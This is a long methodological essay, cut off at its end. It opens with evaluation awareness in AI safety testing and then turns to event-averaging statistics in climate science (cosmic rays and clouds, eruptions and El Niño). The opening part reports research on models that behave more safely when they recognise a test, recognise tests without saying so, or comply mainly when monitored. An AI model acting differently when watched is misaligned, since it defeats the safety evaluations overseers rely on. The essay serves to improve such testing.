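For a training intervention, the most troubling alternative explanation is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI faced this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The researchers used it to try to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. To see whether the models' awareness of being tested affected the results, they inserted passages about being tested into the models' written reasoning, or removed them. These edits changed the rate of covert actions,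 according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Since awareness affects the behaviour that the training targets, it could account for part of any improvement.

To measure that part, an evaluator has to make the same edits with both the original and the trained model. If the gap between them stays the same, awareness probably doesn't explain it. But deleting a sentence about testing may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested, and any edit might disturb its reasoning. Deleting an equally long passage on another subject would show how much of the change comes from editing itself.

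The invented example shows how awareness could produce the whole effect. If a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs, its measured unsafe rate is

a × (unsafe rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (unsafe rate otherwise)

| Invented example | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model recognises the test | 20% | 47% |
| Unsafe rate in those runs | 0% | 0% |
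| Unsafe rate in the other runs | 15% | 15% |
| Measured unsafe rate | 12% | 8% |

In this example, the fine-tune has only taught the model to recognise tests more often. Both models would act unsafely 15% of the time in ordinary use, where neither suspects a test. If the team could observe recognition directly, it could detect the rise in recognition from 20% to 47% with 80% power using about 45 independent runs per arm, far fewer than it needs to measure the unsafe rate.

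Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Like discarding runs that break down, it could leave each arm with a different mix of scenarios.

#### Measuring awareness

Evaluators usually have a judge model search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counted such remarks by an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It found no clear pattern across types of research task, and the model rarely expressed a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation.

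But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to figures from the UK AI Security Institute that Donnelly and colleagues cite, unprompted mentions of testing fell from 11.0% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, however, the share of evaluations they identified rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Asking afterwards can also mislead, because the question itself may make the model think of a test.

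Reading the model's internal activity might avoid both problems. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with a probe, a simple formula that detects a particular pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. At its best layer, the probe distinguished test questions from real users' messages fairly well in every model. But its score predicted poorly which answers would show signs of awareness, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. In four of the six models, the score's correlation with these signs was no stronger than the best correlation obtained from random patterns.

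The test questions and users' messages differed in topic, style and length, so a probe may also be detecting these differences. Heidari and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain their result because the paired prompts matched on all three.

To find out whether such methods detect unspoken awareness, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it believed it was in a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then applied ten probes and two other families of methods to the model's activations. None reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The model also recognised exams more readily than safety tests, adding the sign to 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge benchmark but 5% of answers to one set of harmful requests. It added the sign to 14.8% of answers to real users' messages.

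#### How much awareness matters

The 2026 follow-ups differ on how much awareness changes behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. But this is a correlation, and the scenarios that prompt such remarks may also be the ones in which models are most careful. Knecht and colleagues tested the effect more directly by inserting and removing such remarks in open reasoning models, and found at most small effects on the answers. The effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so a team should measure it in its own evaluation before dismissing an improvement or relying on one.

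Training can also make the problem worse. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that further training could make purpose-built models comply more with a policy, but mainly when they were monitored.

### Checking the explanation

#### Did the intervention happen?

A *manipulation check* measures whether an intervention changed what it was meant to change. The ReAct scaffold in *Safety Under Scaffolding* called the model a second time only if the model used a tool, which it did in about 24% of runs. The other runs were close to direct prompting with a longer prompt, so a small average effect isn't surprising. If the scaffold matters only when the model uses a tool, an average fall of 0.8 points would mean a fall of about 3 points in the runs where it did. In a pilot of another scaffold, the benchmark's instructions stopped GPT-5.2 from using the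 scaffold in all ten cases, so a comparison based on those runs would have found no effect simply because the scaffold wasn't used.

The same check applies to attempts to control awareness. A team could tell both models that they are in a test, then tell both that they are not, and see whether the fine-tune's effect changes. In the model that Donnelly and colleagues built, stating that the interaction was an evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94.3% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 0.2% to 0.4% on a set of agent scenarios. Either the statement didn't raise the model's awareness of being tested in those scenarios, or the sign didn't work there. A team that saw no change in unsafe behaviour there couldn't conclude that awareness was irrelevant.

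#### Placebos and matched controls

A *placebo intervention* copies everything about the real one except the part expected to produce the effect. For a safety fine-tune, the team could train another copy of the original model for just as long on ordinary data. Suppose the unsafe rates in the invented example were 12% for the original, 9% for the placebo and 8% for the safety fine-tune. Only 1 of the 4 points would come from the safety content. The placebo needs several training seeds too. With the assumed 3-point spread between seeds, the difference between one placebo model and one safety model has a standard error of about 4.7 points. With five models of each kind, it falls to about 2.8 points.

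Gringras ran a similar test with prompts, putting 300 questions from each of two benchmarks through a chain of four calls with review instructions that ranged from minimal to aggressive. On BBQ, the minimal version changed no model's score by more than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered scores by 2.3 to 22 points, so the length of the chain can't explain the large declines. On TruthfulQA, the minimal version alone raised Llama 4's score from 69.0% to 79.3%, and aggressive instructions raised it to 87.7%. Without the minimal version for comparison, the whole 18.7-point gain would have looked like the effect of telling the model to check for misconceptions.

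A matched control changes one suspected cause and keeps the rest the same. To test whether longer reasoning could explain the map-reduce results, Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question. Scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, whereas map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions, so longer reasoning alone clearly did not cause the drop.

He also had a control task by accident, because the questions he first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. He added a proper sycophancy test and kept the original questions for comparison. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on the original questions, but under map-reduce 30.9% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and the changes almost cancelled out. A stable average on a control task therefore doesn't prove that the scaffold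 didn't change the model's answers.

#### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts can reveal errors that the scores don't show. Gringras found a gap of 48 points between two commercial scaffolds on the questions about AI. His software took a single capital letter as the answer, so when a reply began "I can determine that...", it recorded "I". Correcting this reduced the gap to 15 points. In another test, no model chose the "unknown" option on BBQ because the software had left the options out of the prompt. The result looked like a dramatic increase in bias. He found both errors by reading the models' inputs and outputs, and says the specification curve had not detected the first.

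Transcripts can also change how a correct score should be interpreted. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ scores, but much of the decline came from excessive caution, as the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6% on questions where the passage gave the answer. The lower scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced.

In the invented example, a person could read all 80 runs that the judge marked unsafe in a day or two. The errors that matter most may be among the 720 runs marked safe. If a reader checks 60 of those at random and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the error rate, which is larger than the 4-point effect. Checking about 300, also with no mistakes, would lower the limit to 1%. The reader shouldn't know which model produced each run, since that could influence borderline judgements.

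#### Situations unlike the training ones

A fine-tune may also teach a model to respond to superficial features of the training scenarios, such as a fictional company or an obviously planted password. New scenarios from the same writer will probably share those features. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even when they never mentioned being tested. A team should therefore have other people write some of the test scenarios and base some on real use.

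If the improvement shrinks as the scenarios become more realistic, awareness is one possible reason. Another is that the original model rarely misbehaves in ordinary situations, which leaves little room for improvement. The team should compare relative reductions as well as percentage-point reductions, because a fall from 12% to 8% and one from 1% to 0.67% both cut the rate of unsafe actions by a third. Detecting the smaller fall with 80% power would take about 11,700 independent runs per arm, so many teams can check for it only by monitoring the model after release.

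## How climate scientists average over events

Climate scientists can't repeat a volcanic eruption or a solar storm to measure its effect on the weather, the way an AI evaluator can rerun a model to check a result. They have only one record of the atmosphere, in which many other things happened at the same time. But that record covers many eruptions and storms, so they can average over them using superposed epoch analysis, also called compositing. Any change that regularly follows an event remains in the average, while unrelated weather mostly cancels out.

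The physicist Charles Chree introduced the method in 1913, in a paper on sunspots and the Earth's magnetism, and some scientists still call it Chree analysis.

### From a time series to a composite

The analysis takes four steps:

1. Choose the *key dates*, one for each event, by a rule that doesn't depend on the quantity under study.
2. Cut a window out of the record around each key date, for instance from 20 days before it to 20 days after.
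3. Stack the windows in a matrix, with one row for each event and one column for each day relative to the key date.
4. Average down each column.

The result is the composite. Its value on day *t* is

C_t = (1/n) Σ_j M_jt

where M_jt is the value for event *j* on day *t*, and n is the number of events. Day 0 is the key date, and day 5 is five days later. The standard error is

ΔC_t = σ_t / √n

where σ_t is the standard deviation of the n values in that column. This is the usual standard error of an average, with events as the independent observations.

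*Composite analysis with Monte Carlo methods* (Laken and Čalogović, 2013) demonstrates this on an artificial series of 400 days. The series is the sum of two regular waves, random noise and a small signal. The signal is a deviation of 0.3 units that lasts five days and recurs every 40 days. The waves and the noise each range from 0 to 1, so the signal is hard to see in any of its ten occurrences. Averaging the ten windows around those occurrences reveals a deviation of about 0.3 around day 0.

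A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Noise that spans one unit over 400 days has a standard deviation of about 0.17. In a single window, the signal is less than two standard deviations high, and a 41-day window will often contain a random value that large. Averaging ten windows reduces the noise to 0.17/√10, or about 0.05, so the signal is between five and six standard errors high.

### Removing slower changes

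The two waves would also add noise to the composite, because each window falls at a different point in their cycles. Laken and Čalogović therefore subtracted from each day's value a running mean, the average of the 21 days centred on that day. This removes seasons and other slow changes and leaves the short-term departures, called anomalies. They chose 21 days because it is three times the longest response they were looking for.

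The filter can distort the response itself. An artificial seven-day dip of 100 units kept its full depth after filtering, but the whole curve moved up by 19 units, so the days on either side seemed above normal although nothing had happened on them. An 11-day dip moved up by about 28 units, and a 15-day dip also lost 9% of its depth. A 21-day filter is therefore suitable only for responses shorter than about a week.

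Leaving slow changes in the data also causes problems. Laken and Čalogović made thousands of composites of cloud cover, each from 20 random dates, and compared the 21-day filter with simply subtracting a straight-line trend. On day 0 the two results typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points of cloud cover. This difference matters because the cloud changes in the dispute below are only a few tenths of a point.

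### Cosmic rays and clouds

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that ionise the air by knocking electrons off its molecules. Some physicists think the resulting ions help tiny airborne particles form, and that some of these grow large enough for cloud droplets to condense on them. If so, fewer cosmic rays would mean less cloud, and the Sun could affect the climate by changing how many cosmic rays reach the Earth.

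The Sun provides natural experiments for testing this. It sometimes throws out a cloud of magnetised gas that shields the Earth from cosmic rays as the cloud passes. The number of cosmic rays reaching the Earth falls within hours or days, then recovers over a week or more. These falls are called *Forbush decreases*, after Scott Forbush, who noticed them in 1937.

Dozens of composite studies of links between the Sun and the atmosphere have produced conflicting results. Laken and Čalogović cite 12 studies that found the expected relationship between cosmic rays and clouds, eight that found no clear relationship, and two that found the opposite. They suspected that differences in method caused the conflict, and used 44 Forbush decreases from 1984 to 1995 to show how. They present the analysis as a demonstration rather than a serious test of whether cosmic rays affect clouds.

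They used the day when cosmic rays reached their minimum as the key date. The fall can begin hours or days earlier, so aligning the events on their start would have blurred the average. They also excluded Forbush decreases within a week of a strong burst of solar protons, because such bursts may ionise the air and offset the loss of cosmic rays. After applying the 21-day filter to a satellite record of global cloud cover, they extracted an 81-day window for each event, from day −40 to day 40.

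#### Random composites

To interpret the composite, a scientist has to know how far an average of 44 windows strays from zero by chance. The standard formulas assume that the values are roughly normally distributed, and some also assume that successive days are independent. Laken and Čalogović avoided both assumptions by measuring the effect of chance directly:

1. Pick 44 dates at random from the cloud record.
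2. Filter, cut and average the data exactly as for the real events.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. For each of the 81 days, find the limits that contain the middle 95% of the 10,000 random values.

A real value outside the limits for its day is significant at the 5% level. The reasoning is the same as in a permutation test, except that the scientist shuffles dates instead of labels. The random dates have no connection with Forbush decreases, but the clouds on those dates still vary as much as they ordinarily do.

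Scientists used this method before computers made it practical to draw many random composites. In 1969, Schuurmans and Oort compared the weather after 81 solar flares with just three random composites. The method needs a long record, because a short one allows few distinct composites. With 12 possible dates and six events, there are only 924. The random dates also have to be fair substitutes for the real ones. If all the events occurred in winter, the random dates should come from winter too.

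#### What the 44 events showed

Cosmic rays fell by 3.0% on day 0, which is 18 times the typical chance deviation. Clouds showed no clear response. Their largest dip, 0.39 points on day −26, and their largest rise, 0.33 points on day −18, both came weeks before the fall in cosmic rays, so the fall can't have caused them. The second-largest dip was 0.37 points on day 5, with a p-value of 0.02.

That p-value is less impressive given that it is one of 81, one for each day. If clouds don't respond, each day still has a 5% chance of falling outside its limits, so about four of the 81 days should do so (81 × 0.05 = 4.05). Laken and Čalogović found six. If the days were independent, six or more would fall outside by chance about 22% of the time, and at least one would do so 98% of the time. This is the same multiple-comparisons problem that arises when an evaluation tests many behaviours.

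A supporter of the theory could fairly argue that day −26 is irrelevant because only the week after the event matters, which makes the dip on day 5 somewhat more interesting. But even if a researcher had named days 1 to 7 in advance, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of seven independent days had a p-value of 0.02 or lower.

### How a baseline creates a false positive

Many researchers compare the clouds after an event with the clouds just before it. Laken and Čalogović tried this with the same 44 events. They *normalised* the data instead of filtering it, subtracting the average of days −10 to −6 from each window. Cloud cover on day 5 was then 0.42 points below this baseline. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gave a p-value of 0.004. Taken alone, this result would look like a highly significant effect of cosmic rays on clouds.

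The t-test assumes that successive days are independent, but today's clouds resemble yesterday's more than last week's. This resemblance is called *autocorrelation*. Averaging over 44 events leaves neighbouring days in the composite autocorrelated, even though the events are roughly independent of one another.

Autocorrelation means that a run of days contains less information than the same number of independent days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.6, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the effective number of independent days in a long run is about (1 − 0.6)/(1 + 0.6), or a quarter, of the actual number. For estimating an average, 81 days would then count as about 20.

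Subtracting a baseline makes the problem worse. If B is the average over the baseline days, the variance of the normalised composite is

Var(C_t − B) = Var(C_t) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(C_t, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how closely the value on day *t* varies with the baseline. It is large on the baseline days, so the normalised values there stay close to zero. It shrinks on days further from the baseline period, where the noise in the baseline adds to that day's own noise. The table shows the result for an invented composite whose values have a standard deviation of 1 before normalisation.

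| Days in the invented composite | Typical chance deviation if days are unrelated | Typical chance deviation if neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 to −6 (the baseline) | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| −5 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.23 |

With a correlation of 0.6, chance deviations on day 5 are about 1.8 times as large as those on the baseline days. A researcher who estimates normal cloud variation from the baseline days will therefore set limits for day 5 that are much too narrow. Similarly, in the real data, the dip on day 5 was 3.5 standard deviations deep when measured against the variation on the baseline days, but only 1.89 when measured against the variation that chance produces on day 5.

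Laken and Čalogović got the second figure by normalising each random composite to its own days −10 to −6 and then calculating separate limits for each day. These limits are narrow around the baseline and widen on either side. The p-value for day 5 rose from 0.004 to 0.06.

The filtered data had given a p-value of 0.02 for the same day. Both p-values are valid, because each describes how often chance would produce such a dip in data treated that way. But calculating both and reporting only the 0.02 would be p-hacking.

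### Using only the strongest events

If cosmic rays affect clouds, the effect should be clearest after the biggest Forbush decreases. *Cosmic ray decreases affect atmospheric aerosols and clouds* (Svensmark, Bondo and Svensmark, 2009) ranked 26 events from 1989 to 2005 by how much each reduced the ionisation of the lower atmosphere. After the strongest ones, the liquid water in clouds over the oceans fell by up to 7%, reaching its minimum about a week after cosmic rays reached theirs. Cloud cover also declined in two satellite records, and a network of ground stations recorded fewer fine particles in the air. Svensmark and colleagues argued that other researchers had missed the effect because they averaged in too many weak events, whose effects were too small to distinguish from normal variation in the weather.

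Strong events are rare, so averaging over only those leaves more noise. Of the 55 Forbush decreases on Laken and Čalogović's initial list, 28 were below 5% and only six reached 10%. An average over six events is about three times as noisy as one over 55. With ten events, they calculated, global cloud cover would have to change by more than about 0.6 percentage points to be significant. Studying a smaller region also adds noise. For an area covering 1% of the Earth's surface, the threshold with ten events rises to about 6.3 points.

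Whether it helps to average only the strongest events depends on how the response grows with event strength. If the response is proportional to strength and every window is equally noisy, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the average strength times the square root of the number of events. Svensmark and colleagues rank events by strength, which they measure as the loss of ionisation as a percentage of its normal change over a solar cycle.

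| Events averaged | Average strength | Average strength × √(number of events) |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest | 87 | 194 |
| All 26 | 53 | 272 |

If the response is proportional to an event's strength, averaging all 26 events should give a result about 40% clearer than averaging only the five strongest. Using only the top five helps if weaker events have disproportionately little effect, for instance because clouds respond only to very large changes.

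#### Testing a subset

To test whether strength matters, researchers can compare the six strongest events with other groups of six from the same 55. A comparison with random dates doesn't show that strength matters, because if all 55 events shared a dip on some day, whether real or by chance, any six of them would probably show it too.

Laken and Čalogović suggest making many random sets of 55 dates whose average on day 0 matches that of the real set. The researcher then draws six dates from each set and counts how often their average is as extreme as that of the six strongest events. In a simpler version, the researcher draws the six from the real 55 events, which can be done in about 29 million ways. If the six strongest events show a larger dip than 95% of the random groups of six, that is some evidence that stronger events have larger effects.

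If the researcher tried several cut-offs, such as the top four, five and six, the random draws have to repeat that choice too.

### The 2016 reply

Critics objected that the 2009 paper had judged significance by the average variance over a 36-day window. In *The response of clouds and aerosols to cosmic ray decreases*, Svensmark, Enghoff and colleagues (2016) instead added up the changes from day 3 to day 13 after each event and compared the total with totals from 10,000 random composites, which are sets of random dates. Because the random totals cover the same number of consecutive days, this test accounts for autocorrelation. It also produces one result instead of one per day, which removes most of the multiple-comparisons problem.

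For cloud water over the oceans, the real decline was larger than this share of the random ones:

| Events averaged | Share of random declines that were smaller |
|---|---|
| Five strongest | 99.99% |
| All 26, weighted by strength | 99.68% |
| All 26, weighted equally | 95.72% |

The first two results are hard to explain as ordinary noise. The third has a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test and about 0.09 in a two-sided test.

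If clouds responded in proportion to an event's strength, adding weaker events should have made the result clearer. Svensmark and colleagues expected it to weaken instead, because weaker events add noise with little signal. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that the other 21 events added almost nothing to the decline, although they averaged about half the strength of the top five. Either clouds respond only to the very largest events, or the weather after those five was unusual by chance.

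Other evidence points to a more gradual relationship. In 2009, Svensmark and colleagues plotted the deepest dip after each event against the event's strength, and found that stronger events tended to have deeper dips in all four data sets. In a comparison with random dates, the slope was significant at the 5% level in three data sets and just missed that level in the fourth.

#### Four data sets and five events

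The later paper also reports results for the five strongest events after 1998 in four separate sources. The significance was 98.97% for fine particles in the air, 99.92% for cloud water, and 99.98% and 99.90% for two satellite records of cloud cover. This agreement makes a faulty instrument an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against chance, because all four sources observed the same atmosphere after the same five dates. Unusual weather after those dates would have shown up in all four, so the sample size is still only five events.

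The later test also reused events that had already been studied. The 2009 paper had found declines after these events, about a week after the cosmic-ray minimum, and the later test looked at days 3 to 13. That window has a physical basis, since new particles need several days to grow large enough to affect clouds, and moving it by a day or two didn't change the overall conclusions. But the researchers already knew roughly where the dip was. New events would provide a better test, but the paper notes that no strong one had occurred after 2007.

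#### Replies to the studies that found nothing

Some of the earlier null results are weak evidence. Čalogović and colleagues (2010) used six events, which ranked only 5th, 8th, 10th, 13th, 15th and 24th on the 2016 list. They also studied low clouds, which higher clouds often hide from satellites. Svensmark and colleagues got a significance of 95.7% with the same six events and the less noisy data on cloud water. Kristjánsson and colleagues (2008) averaged 22 events, most of them minor, and their signal improved when they kept only the six strongest. Another study relied partly on monthly averages, in which a response lasting a few days would be hard to find.

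The physical evidence is mixed. Several changes after the strongest events fit the proposed mechanism. Cloud droplets became slightly larger, as they should if there are fewer particles for water to condense on, and the decline appeared in liquid clouds but not in ice clouds. Changes in sunlight and ultraviolet radiation seemed too small to explain the decline. But in large computer models of the atmosphere, small changes in the number of new particles mostly vanish before the particles grow big enough to form droplets. Svensmark and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and conclude that the models underestimate the effect of ions.

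Svensmark, Enghoff and Shaviv (2021) later estimated the effect on the Earth's energy balance at 1 to 2 watts per square metre, five to seven days after the event. Their estimate again comes from the five strongest Forbush decreases, so it extends the claim but adds few events to the evidence.

### What the null result rules out

Laken and Čalogović note that their composite of 44 events, like any null result, can only put an upper limit on the size of an effect. Cosmic rays fell by about 3%, and no clear change in cloud cover exceeded the 1% significance limit of about 0.40 points. They conclude that a 1% change in cosmic rays alters cloud cover by at most 0.13 points (0.40/3).

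Even this limit is somewhat too strict, because a true response of exactly 0.40 points would reach significance only about half the time. A confidence interval gives a safer bound. On day 5 it runs from a fall of 0.78 points to a rise of 0.04 points, so the data for that day are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.26 points for each 1% change in cosmic rays.

The effect Svensmark and colleagues reported in 2009 is smaller than either limit. Laken and Čalogović summarise it as a 1.7-point fall in cloud cover after an 18% fall in cosmic rays, or about 0.09 points for each 1%. At that rate, a 3% fall in cosmic rays would reduce cloud cover by 0.28 points. Chance deviations in the composite of 44 events are typically about 0.15 points, so a test on the right day would have detected a 0.28-point response about 44% of the time. The filter lowers that chance further if the response lasts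 as long as Svensmark and colleagues believe, because it makes an 11-day dip look about a quarter shallower when measured from zero.

Laken and Čalogović calculate that a 0.28-point response would need at least 50 events to reach significance. With 50 events, a study would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real response of that size. An 80% chance of detecting it on a single chosen day would require about 100 events.

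Longer records provide a separate check. Cosmic rays vary by about 20% over the roughly 11-year solar cycle. If cloud cover changes linearly by 0.13 points for each 1% change in cosmic rays, it should rise and fall by as much as 2.6 points over the cycle. Laken and Čalogović report that 26 years of satellite observations show no such cycle, so they think the true effect is probably well below their limit.

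## Event averaging compared with pooling AI runs

Forbush decreases happen several times a year, but volcanic eruptions large enough to cool the planet happen only a few times a century, so an average over them includes very few events. Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether such eruptions also trigger El Niño, and their dispute shows what can go wrong when researchers can't repeat an event. A minority of AI evaluators also can't repeat the event they are studying.

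### Do eruptions trigger El Niño?

During El Niño, which occurs every few years, the surface of the central and eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm, changing rainfall and temperatures around the world. The opposite, cold phase is La Niña. A large volcanic eruption puts sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms a haze that reflects sunlight and cools the planet for a few years. Since the 1980s, some scientists have argued that eruptions also make El Niño more likely. In one proposed mechanism, the haze cools tropical Africa faster than the ocean, which weakens the winds that normally keep warm water in the western Pacific.

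Thermometer records cover few large eruptions, so researchers reconstruct earlier temperatures from tree rings and corals. Most tree-ring studies found El Niño-like warming in the year after an eruption. The longest coral record, from Palmyra atoll in the tropical Pacific, showed no consistent response. The coral grew where El Niño occurs, but its record covers only 535 of the past 1,000 years. The tree-ring records are continuous, but the trees grew on distant land and reflect El Niño only through its effects on local weather, which eruptions also affect directly.

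Zhu, Emile-Geay and colleagues (2022), in *A re-appraisal of the ENSO response to volcanism with paleoclimate data assimilation*, combined both kinds of evidence in one reconstruction. ENSO, the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, is the cycle of warm and cold phases in the Pacific. They used superposed epoch analysis to average Pacific temperatures around 22 large eruptions and compared the result with averages around random years without eruptions. The Pacific was not significantly warmer in the first year after an eruption. Warming in the second year crossed the 95% threshold, but not when they left out eruptions after 1850.

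The choice of eruptions affected the result more than the choice of tree rings or corals. Zhu and colleagues selected eruptions by the amount of sulphur they put into the stratosphere, estimated from ice cores. Li and colleagues (2013), who had reported a clear link with El Niño, used an explosivity index based on how much ash and rock a volcano throws out. Only six eruptions since 1300 met both criteria. Both teams' reconstructions showed a first-year warming greater than 99% of the random averages when the explosivity list was used, but neither showed a significant first-year warming with the sulphur list.

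Sulphur is the better criterion because sulphur blocks sunlight. The result from the explosivity list also depended heavily on eruptions after 1850. Without them, the warming fell to about the 90% level.

The lack of a significant response does not rule out a modest effect. Suppose winter temperatures in this part of the Pacific have a standard deviation of 1°C. An average over 22 eruptions then has a standard error of 0.21°C, and the true warming must be about 0.6°C for the average to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting 0.3°C with the same probability would take 88 eruptions, or roughly 4,000 years at the rate of the past millennium.

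#### A check on false positives

Zhu and colleagues also tested how often event averaging finds an effect that isn't there. They picked random years from a 4,000-year climate simulation without eruptions to serve as fake eruptions, and repeated this 10,000 times. With three fake eruptions, the average exceeded the 95% threshold in 0.04% of attempts, and with ten it never did. They concluded that small samples are unlikely to cause false positives.

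These rates are suspiciously low, because a test at the 95% level should give a false positive 5% of the time, however many events it includes. At the 80% level, the rate should have been 20%, but it was 10.6% with three fake eruptions and 1.2% with ten. Rates would fall like this if the threshold came from the spread of single years, since an average over several years varies much less than one year does. A threshold that strict would also miss most real effects. The main analysis probably doesn't have this problem, because its random averages contained as many years as the real ones.

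### How much depends on a few eruptions

With so few events, one or two unusual ones can determine the average. Rao, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *A double bootstrap approach to Superposed Epoch Analysis to evaluate response uncertainty*, measure this by resampling the list of events itself. They applied the method to the cooling of the Northern Hemisphere in summer, using 20 tropical eruptions since 1100:

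1. Draw ten of the 20 eruptions at random, using each at most once.
2. Average the temperatures around those ten.
3. Repeat with 1,000 different sets of ten, and record the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages.
4. Average around ten random years, 10,000 times, to find how large a cooling chance would produce.

The first three steps show how much the answer depends on which eruptions are listed. The last is the usual test against random dates.

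The median cooling in the year after an eruption was 0.47°C. Even the 95th percentile, which represents sets of eruptions with unusually little cooling, was significant at the 1% level. The cooling therefore doesn't depend on a few eruptions, although some didn't fit the pattern. For example, 1586 was warm even though Colima in Mexico had erupted the year before. Rao and colleagues also found that wildfire years in the western United States were unusually dry, whichever 50 of the 98 fire years they drew.

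They did not apply the method to El Niño, but the difference between the two lists of eruptions suggests that the El Niño result would be much less stable.

The width of the resulting range depends on how many events each set contains, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. If *s* is the standard deviation of the response from event to event, the averages of sets of *m* events from a list of *n* have a standard deviation of

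s × √( (1/m) × (1 − m/n) )

When each set contains half the events, this simplifies to s/√n, the ordinary standard error for the whole list. Sets of five eruptions would have made the range about 1.7 times as wide, and sets of 15 would have narrowed it by the same factor. The method is still useful because it can show that the range is lopsided, which a standard error cannot.

An AI evaluator can do the same with scenarios. In the invented example with the fine-tune, the team could draw 20 of its 40 scenarios 1,000 times and recalculate the effect each time. About 90% of the estimates would lie between 0.5 and 7.5 points. But resampling can only show how much the estimate varies across subsets of the existing list. Resampling the explosivity list would not have shown researchers that sulphur was a better criterion.

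### Another statistic, another answer

Dee and Steiger (2022), in *ENSO’s Response to Volcanism in a Data Assimilation‐Based Paleoclimate Reconstruction*, used a 2,000-year reconstruction, which gave them more eruptions. They found a weak El Niño-like warming in the year after large tropical eruptions. The warming was not significant at the 95% level in superposed epoch analysis or in a method that sorts each year's map of Pacific temperatures into typical patterns, but it was significant in a t-test comparing the whole distribution of temperatures after eruptions with that in other years.

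Dee and Steiger suggest that event averaging may not be sensitive enough to detect a response when the Pacific varies so much by itself. Event averaging does have low power when there are few events. But a t-test also compares averages, so the t-test may have reached significance by treating the data as more independent than they are. The significant result was also only one of three, which makes it weaker evidence.

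### What was already happening

The three best-known eruptions of the late 20th century, Agung in 1963, El Chichón in 1982 and Pinatubo in 1991, all coincided with an El Niño that had started before the eruption. An average over these three would show a warm Pacific afterwards even if eruptions had no effect on it. *The importance of ENSO phase during volcanic eruptions for detection and attribution* (Lehner, Schurer and colleagues, 2016) reports that reconstructions suggest three eruptions of this size in a row had not coincided with El Niño in at least 700 years.

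Lehner and colleagues were studying a different question, why climate models seemed to exaggerate the global cooling after volcanic eruptions. El Niño warms the planet, and the real eruptions happened to coincide with El Niños, which offset part of the cooling. In the simulations, El Niños came at random times, so they offset much less of it on average. Among simulations with an El Niño in the winter after each eruption, the cooling was consistent with observations. The coincidence may not explain the whole discrepancy, because one group's model still cooled too much when it was made to follow the real sequence of El Niños.

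Selecting simulations this way is reasonable if the El Niños would have happened anyway. If eruptions cause them, the selection removes part of the eruptions' effect. The same problem arises when evaluators discard AI runs in which the model mentions being tested.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Comparison of Global Climatic Responses to Large Tropical Volcanic Eruptions* (He, Tejedor and colleagues, 2026) compares tree-ring records, nine reconstructions that combine such records with climate models, and two sets of simulations. All the temperature data showed global cooling after eruptions, averaging about 0.2°C in the first year, but the results for El Niño were inconsistent. The central Pacific was generally warmer than before the eruptions in one reconstruction and cooler in two others. He, Tejedor and colleagues infer that any effect of eruptions on El Niño is weak compared with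 the Pacific's natural variation, and that differences between the data sets probably explain much of the disagreement in the literature.

*The Impact of Volcanic Eruptions on Tropical Hydroclimate*, a review by D'Agostino, Fang and colleagues (2026), reports that reconstructions of Pacific temperature disagree with each other, while most climate models now produce an El Niño-like response to eruptions. The choice of measure may explain some of the difference. An eruption cools the whole tropics, so the central Pacific can warm relative to its surroundings without warming in absolute terms. For instance, if the tropics cooled by 0.3°C and the central Pacific by 0.1°C, an absolute measure would show cooling and a relative one would show warming of 0.2°C.

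However, Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result with the relative measure, because the few old coral records contain too little information about the rest of the tropics. D'Agostino and colleagues cite a reconstruction of air pressure that does show an El Niño-like weakening of Pacific winds after eruptions. They say the prevailing view is that eruptions may change the odds of El Niño but don't reliably trigger one.

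### Simulating the same years with and without an eruption

A climate model lets scientists repeat history with one change. They simulate several years with an eruption, then simulate the same years without it. One pair of simulations isn't enough, because weather is chaotic and the two would drift apart for reasons unrelated to the eruption. The scientists therefore repeat both versions many times from slightly different starting conditions. The resulting set of simulations is an *ensemble*, and the effect is a simple difference:

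effect = average with the eruption − average without the eruption

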